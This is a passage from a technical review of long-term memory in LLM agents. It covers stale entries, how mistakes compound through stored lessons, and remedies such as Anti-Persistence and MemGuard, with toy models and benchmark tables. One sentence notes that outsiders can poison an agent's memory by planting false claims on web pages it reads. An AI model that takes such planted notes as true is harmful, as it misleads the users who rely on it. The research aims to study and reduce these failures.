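PACMI gives weaker support for following dependencies. It withdraws an entry's dependants much as Doyle's program does, though it sorts entries into four states instead of two. Without the withdrawal step, it made 11 errors on 300 questions instead of three, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). People had supplied the links between entries by hand. Each case had only six old entries, so the model nearly always saw the new fact anyway. The step might matter more in a larger store.

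A program can also look for dependencies when new information arrives instead of recording them in advance. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised such indirect consequences 69% of the time when asked directly. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride, the model objected only 14% of the time.

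The researchers' own system, CUPMem, has a model consider which parts of the user's life a change might affect, then judge each old entry about those parts. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but reached only 43% on ordinary requests that depended on an indirect consequence. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may need less help.

Inferring dependencies risks withdrawing entries that are still valid. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel plan, which a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate even though the topic is the same. A change of destination, however, can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination. TRACE therefore has a model propose conflicts and then check each one against the original messages. Both steps rely on the model's judgement, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026)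 warns that mistakes about dependencies lead to missed or unnecessary revisions.

Rebuilding a withdrawn entry is also difficult. A model that rewrites a summary after the move to Oslo may produce a different one each time, and the new version may contain errors that the old one didn't. By contrast, when a spreadsheet cell changes, the program recalculates everything that depends on it and always gets the same result. *MemShift* points out that software build systems benefit from this property.

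Few researchers work on removing or undoing entries. The survey of 435 works that Bronsdon cited, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), sorted them by the operations they deal with:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Updating | 127 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Undoing the effects of a bad entry | 27 |

A work can count in several rows, and the survey doesn't cover the whole field. Ding and colleagues also deliberately searched for work on topics such as deletion and recovery, so the last two rows probably overstate how much of the field such work makes up. They found that systems that replace an outdated fact rarely re-examine the summaries and skills derived from it. Such a system could store the Oslo address and still recommend the dentist on Park Row.

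## Error accumulation: mistakes that feed later mistakes

Besides outdated entries, a store collects entries that were wrong from the start. These can lead to more wrong entries, because the model reads old entries before it writes the text for new ones.

### A toy model

A very simple model shows how much this feedback can matter. Suppose that the language model reads one entry before each answer, namely its own previous answer, and that the program saves the new answer as the next entry. The answer is wrong with probability a if the entry was correct, and with probability b if the entry was wrong. If p is the chance that the current entry is wrong, then

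chance that the next entry is wrong = (1 − p) × a + p × b

The error rate settles where this equals p, which gives

p = a ÷ (1 − b + a)

Let a be 0.1. The last column shows what happens if a checker catches and corrects half of all new errors before the program saves them, which halves both a and b.

| b | Long-run error rate | With half of new errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 6% |
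| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |

In the first row, wrong entries do no harm, and the checker halves the error rate. In the last row, it cuts the rate to a sixth, because every error it catches would probably have led to others. If the checker could only discard errors instead of correcting them, the previous entry would stay in place even if it was wrong, and the last row's error rate would fall only from 50% to 33%.

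Errors build up gradually. With b at 0.9 and a store that starts empty, the first answer is wrong 10% of the time, the third 24% and the tenth 45%. A developer who tests only the first few answers would see a fairly reliable system. The error rate never reaches 100% unless b is 1, because the model sometimes answers correctly despite a wrong entry.

An experiment in Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gives rough estimates of a and b. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and succeeded 40% of the time with correct written skills, 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule, and 23% with no skills. The failure rates a and b are therefore about 0.6 and 0.8. If every success produced a correct skill and every failure a wrong one, the formula would give a long-run failure rate of 75%. The agent would then succeed 25% of the time, barely more than the 23% without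 skills and well below the 40% with correct ones. This assumption is too harsh, because a model can learn something true from a failure. The estimates are also imprecise, because they come from only 30 tasks.

### How an error spreads

The toy model covers only direct reuse, in which the language model reads a wrong entry and acts on it. In BeliefBank, a false entry about poodles and mammals led to a second false entry in this way. BeliefBank's relevant feedback also reached an F1 of only 74.5, instead of 79.5, when the context came from Macaw's uncorrected first answers. Mistakes can also feed later mistakes in two other ways that matter for stores that hold lessons.

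One source of error is repeated rewriting, which can distort correct lessons. Suppose an accounting agent has correctly learned that German invoices use a comma as the decimal sign and British ones use a point. During an update, the model merges these lessons into "Invoices use a comma as the decimal sign." The merging introduced the error, since every invoice the agent had processed was correct.

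The other is error reproduction, a term from Wang and colleagues. Suppose the agent once tried to export a table during an outage and saved the lesson "The export button doesn't work, so copy the rows by hand." It follows this lesson in its next ten tasks. A developer then notices the mistake and deletes the lesson, but the store still holds ten records of the agent successfully copying rows by hand. When the model next looks for lessons in those records, it may well write that copying by hand is the reliable method, which restores the error in an entry that looks well supported.

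Wang and colleagues break this process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the model draws a new lesson from at least one episode in which it had a faulty lesson in its context, α the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the program saves it. The chance that a round of lesson-writing adds a faulty lesson in this way is

q × α × η

With q at 0.5, α at 0.4 and η at 0.9, the formula gives 18%. Deleting the old lesson doesn't lower q straight away, because the episodes remain. A program can lower q by ignoring those episodes, or lower η by checking lessons before it saves them. The formula describes one round and doesn't imply that errors keep growing.

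*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how mistakes compound within a single task. A memory store can also carry them into later tasks. Outsiders can plant false entries too, for example by putting false claims on a web page that an agent reads and takes notes on.

### Correct solutions, faulty lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested distortion with error-free material. They used grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions to those 19, had it write lessons from them, and then retested it on the same puzzles with the lessons in its context.

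In the one-pass condition, GPT-5.4 received all the solutions together and wrote its lessons in one update. In the streaming condition, it updated its lessons after each puzzle, as a working agent might, and went through the set ten times. Accuracy stayed at or just below 100% with the one-pass lessons, but fell to about 54% with the streamed ones.

The choice of puzzles probably exaggerates this fall. GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzles every time, so it will tend to score lower on a second attempt at puzzles chosen because it solved them once. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and the streamed ones 55.8%, a gap of 14 points instead of more than 40.

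A larger test gives a fairer comparison. It used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, the average had barely changed, but GPT-5.4 no longer solved 11 of the puzzles in any run. Bad luck can't explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row. Its accuracy on the other 22 works out to about 83%, so the early lessons helped with some puzzles but made others practically unsolvable. By the tenth round, accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64%.

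The stored lessons had become wrong. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, since the weights stayed fixed and no new kind of puzzle displaced the old ones. A long context wasn't the cause either, since accuracy dropped by less than four points when Zhang and colleagues filled the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles.

Other tasks showed a similar pattern. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 mini reached 64% success after eight examples with a lesson-writing method called Agent Workflow Memory. After 128 examples, its success rate had fallen to 20%, the same as with no memory, while raw records of the same shopping trips stayed useful. On ALFWorld's household tasks, streamed lessons scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons written in one pass.

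### Newer models with control of their own notes

A natural reply is that a more capable model would manage its memory better if nobody forced it to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues therefore put four newer models into a coding agent, OpenCode, and let them read, revise and delete their notes as they liked. The researchers tested each on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
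|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models rose above their no-memory scores, peaked early, between steps 32 and 128, and then fell. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished higher than it had started.

The fall from the peak overstates the damage. The best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one, so almost any fluctuating series ends below its peak. GPT-5.5's peak was also only one puzzle above its no-memory score. The same problem affects the paper's test of seven published memory systems, every one of which fell from its peak in at least one setting. The no-memory score is a safer baseline. On average, the four models scored 42% without memory and 39% after 400 steps with it. The difference is too small to show harm, but it does show that the models gained no lasting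 benefit overall from a long run of experience.

### Where the rewriting goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model often groups the wrong experiences together. When it was free to keep raw examples, it took 71 updates and 568 examples before its collection covered all six puzzle types. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different types into one lesson.

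A stored lesson can also omit the conditions under which it holds. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when the task also required washing the object. In a series of 15 science tasks, one store merged lessons from all the tasks so far, while another started over for each task. The merged store collected overly general lessons about five times as fast, according to a model that graded the entries. In WebShop, a single bad lesson led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing only that lesson raised the success rate.

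The third cause is too little variety in the stream, which tends to make lessons too specific. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the lessons still worked on exact copies but failed on simple variations. A mixed stream tends to have the opposite effect and make lessons too general.

To find out which part of an update does the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 one solved puzzle at a time, always in the same order, and restricted what it could see or change:

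| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

Without any memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%. The solved puzzles thus doubled its accuracy, while lessons that it kept rewriting added less than five points.

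The table only weakly supports the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting and changing nothing else recovered 6.8 of the 33.4 points lost, which is no more than the standard deviation between repeat runs. Hiding the old lessons recovered another 20 points. Apparently, when the model sees an imperfect lesson, it writes another one like it. Deletion also helped, presumably because it removed some of the bad examples.

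Hiding the old lessons is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating entries it can't see. With the lessons hidden and eight puzzles processed at a time, it built up nearly five times as many entries and eventually ran out of context. Hiding also stopped helping at that batch size, which required only an eighth as many updates. Updating less often is a simpler measure. With 32 puzzles per update, the ordinary rewriting method reached 59.0% instead of 43.2%.

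Another partial remedy is to make the model more sceptical of what it reads. The researchers ran an automatic search for better instructions, which raised accuracy with a badly damaged store from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instruction was to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicts with the model's own reasoning. In the toy model, this amounts to lowering b. However, a more sceptical language model may also ignore good lessons.

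Raw records did well outside the puzzles too. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory, 75.3% with ACE's list of lessons and 91.1% with the raw records ACE had drawn them from. Lessons did better in a few cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, ACE reached 74%, while the best selection of raw records reached 70%. All the records in these tests fitted into the context together, but the records of an agent that works for years won't. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent will eventually need lessons of some kind.

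### Lessons that last for one task

An agent can use lessons without saving them. Wang and colleagues propose this in a method called Anti-Persistence, which keeps episodes and writes new guidance for each task:

1. The program finds up to ten similar past tasks and checks which kind of help worked on them. The options are raw episodes, action patterns taken from successes, a general strategy, and warnings taken from failures.
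2. It chooses one kind of help and retrieves suitable episodes. For warnings, it takes up to five failures and one success for contrast.
3. The model writes the guidance, unless the program chose raw episodes, and then attempts the task with this help in its context.
4. The program saves the episode, the kind of help and the result. It discards the guidance.

To choose, the program gives each kind of help a score:

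score = average reward on similar tasks + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of similar tasks the program found, and n is how many of them used that kind of help. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the model had to write guidance. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. The second term favours options the program has rarely tried, so that one early failure doesn't permanently rule out a useful option.

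In the paper's worked example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In earlier failures, it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up and put a potato on the table before heating it. The model writes two warnings, to hold an object before heating it and to heat it before putting it down, and a third about going straight to the microwave. The agent completes the task, and the program deletes the warnings. If the agent later has to heat a mug, the model writes new warnings from the episodes.

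The researchers tested the method with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The program then froze the memory and tested the agent on other tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% |
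| Episodes only | 53.5% |
| Reflexion | 52.9% |
| Episodes and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations. The two exceptions were both with Gemma 4 31B: Reflexion scored 98.0% on ALFWorld, against 97.3% for Anti-Persistence, and the store with both episodes and lessons scored 56.3% on ScienceWorld, against 54.1%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Writing guidance for each task did not increase the number of model calls. Anti-Persistence used about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for episodes only, partly because it sometimes skipped the guidance and partly because some tasks took fewer steps.

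A more direct test changed only whether the program discarded the guidance after the task or saved it for later use. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when the guidance was discarded but only 26.7% when it was saved, slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. Saving the guidance lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate there by only 3.3 percentage points. Saved lessons may do less harm to models that are better at judging when a lesson applies, but two models are too few to establish that.

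Even screened lessons could lower performance. In a separate WebShop test, GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before the program saved it. This raised the lessons-only store's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers don't report how much these figures varied between runs.

The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if the agent did at least five points worse on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced new lessons back to the episodes that produced them. In most of six settings, new lessons were more often suspect if they came from episodes in which the agent had seen a suspect lesson. The largest difference was 55 points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Lessons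 used on hard tasks will look bad, and so will new lessons that come from those tasks and are later used on similar ones. The researchers claim only an association.

Anti-Persistence also doesn't block error reproduction. It prevents the direct reuse of a bad lesson, but an episode shaped by bad guidance stays in the store, and the model can draw the same conclusion from it again. Its good results therefore can't show how much error reproduction harmed the other methods, because direct reuse may explain most of the difference.

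### A landmark on the wrong side of a mountain

In Anthropic's Pokémon experiments, a model once traced an error in its notes and corrected it. According to 机器之心, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance, a player can drop down a ledge to the earlier route but can't climb back up. Claude used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed it on the east side.

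When Claude left the building, it therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain, and it added a note that Mt. Moon was finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west. The first false note had now led to a second one and to a false explanation for the fall. If Claude had saved that explanation as a lesson, the result would have been a clear case of error reproduction, because correcting the building's location would not have removed the lesson.

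Anthropic then ran its dreaming process on the notes. Claude compared them with transcripts of earlier play, found the wrong location and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked back to the mountain and reached the next city. In the run with the uncorrected notes, it went back to the earlier route three times, said it would stop, and continued only after an automatic reply. It then retreated to the city before the mountain and never got across.

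This is a single comparison in a game that involves luck, but the account of how the wrong note led to the falls is specific enough to be convincing. The repair worked because the transcripts contained evidence from the game. The old file versions in Anthropic's hosted memory help less with such an error, because someone first has to work out which version was the last correct one.

### Scores that stay with an entry

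A program can also check the agent's work before saving anything. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model verifies each attempt after the task ends. It gives separate ratings from 1 to 5 for whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions worked, and whether the approach would carry over to other tasks. The model sees only what the agent could see, such as error messages and the results of public tests. The program rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

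Suppose an attempt gets ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, these become 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.69. A lesson needs an average of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60 before the agent can use it as ordinary advice, so the lesson from this attempt falls just short of the first threshold. The program can keep the lesson as provisional or reject it. The program stores lessons from failures separately and presents them as warnings.

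MemGuard saves the score, confidence, verdict and date with each entry, whereas an ordinary filter would discard the ratings at this point. It uses this information again when it ranks search results, settles conflicts or archives old material. An entry that resembles the new task but has weak support can therefore rank below a slightly less similar one with strong support.

Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on command-line work, software repairs and two sets of web tasks. It had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. The largest gains over ReasoningBank came on WebArena:

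| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Filter only | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

The paper concludes that one-time filtering is not the main reason for the improvement. On WebArena, this is true only for Qwen-3.5-Plus. With the other three models, the filter alone provided most of the gain over ReasoningBank. The results on command-line tasks fit the conclusion better. MemGuard scored about three points higher than ReasoningBank with each model, and the filter accounted for only 0.2 points of that gain with three of the four models.

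The verifier makes mistakes too. It agreed with the researchers' judgement in 86% of the cases they checked with one model and 83% with another. Of 60 attempts that the verifier had wrongly accepted, MemGuard's later checks stopped 38 from becoming active entries and let 22 through. When the researchers changed 30% of the verdicts to simulate a worse verifier, MemGuard lost up to 2.6 points less than the filter alone. A verifier that makes the same mistake every time would be a harder test, because the saved scores would consistently favour the wrong entries.

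### Whether the findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that lessons got worse with repeated updating. But over a stream of 2,294 software issues, MemGuard solved about three percentage points more of them than ReasoningBank, and its lead grew later in the stream. The Stainless pages also improved as Anthropic's agents revised them over 128 sessions.

The results seem to conflict largely because the experiments involved different errors. Every solution in the puzzle experiment was correct, so MemGuard's verifier should have accepted them all. The verifier scores each attempt and gives that same score to every lesson drawn from it. A careless lesson from a sound attempt would enter the store with a high score, though a later check might still find that it conflicts with another entry. MemGuard is better suited to stopping lessons from bad attempts, which real agents often make. MemGuard's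 lead over ReasoningBank also doesn't rule out a decline in MemGuard itself, because ReasoningBank could have been getting worse faster.

Access to the raw episodes also explains part of the difference. The agents that wrote the Stainless pages compared their statements with the original files, and Claude corrected its landmark by reading transcripts. In the streaming experiment, the model revised old lessons without rereading all the solutions behind them, so a detail lost in one update was hard to recover in the next. Anti-Persistence avoids this problem because it writes its guidance directly from episodes.

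But even when a system keeps episodes, the model may do better reading lessons. The MemGuard experiments included Synapse, a system that shows the agent raw records of earlier attempts. With Qwen-3.5-Plus on WebArena, Synapse scored 45.0%, less than a point above the agent with no memory, while ReasoningBank's lessons reached 50.5%. The solved puzzles were probably more useful than these records because each was a short, correct solution to a closely related problem. Records of web tasks are longer, depend on the details of particular pages, and include failures. For web tasks, it may be better to give the agent lessons and keep the records for checking those lessons.

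Even a complete record can't expose an error that determined what the agent tried. In the earlier example, the agent copied rows by hand in all ten records and never tried the export button again, so a check against the records would support the false lesson. The agent needs new evidence, which it could get by doing some tasks without its lessons. Suppose the language model in the toy model, with b at 0.9, answers a quarter of the questions without reading an entry and gets 20% of those wrong. The store's long-run error rate then falls from 50% to 31%, even though an answer without an entry is twice as likely to be wrong as one that follows a correct entry.
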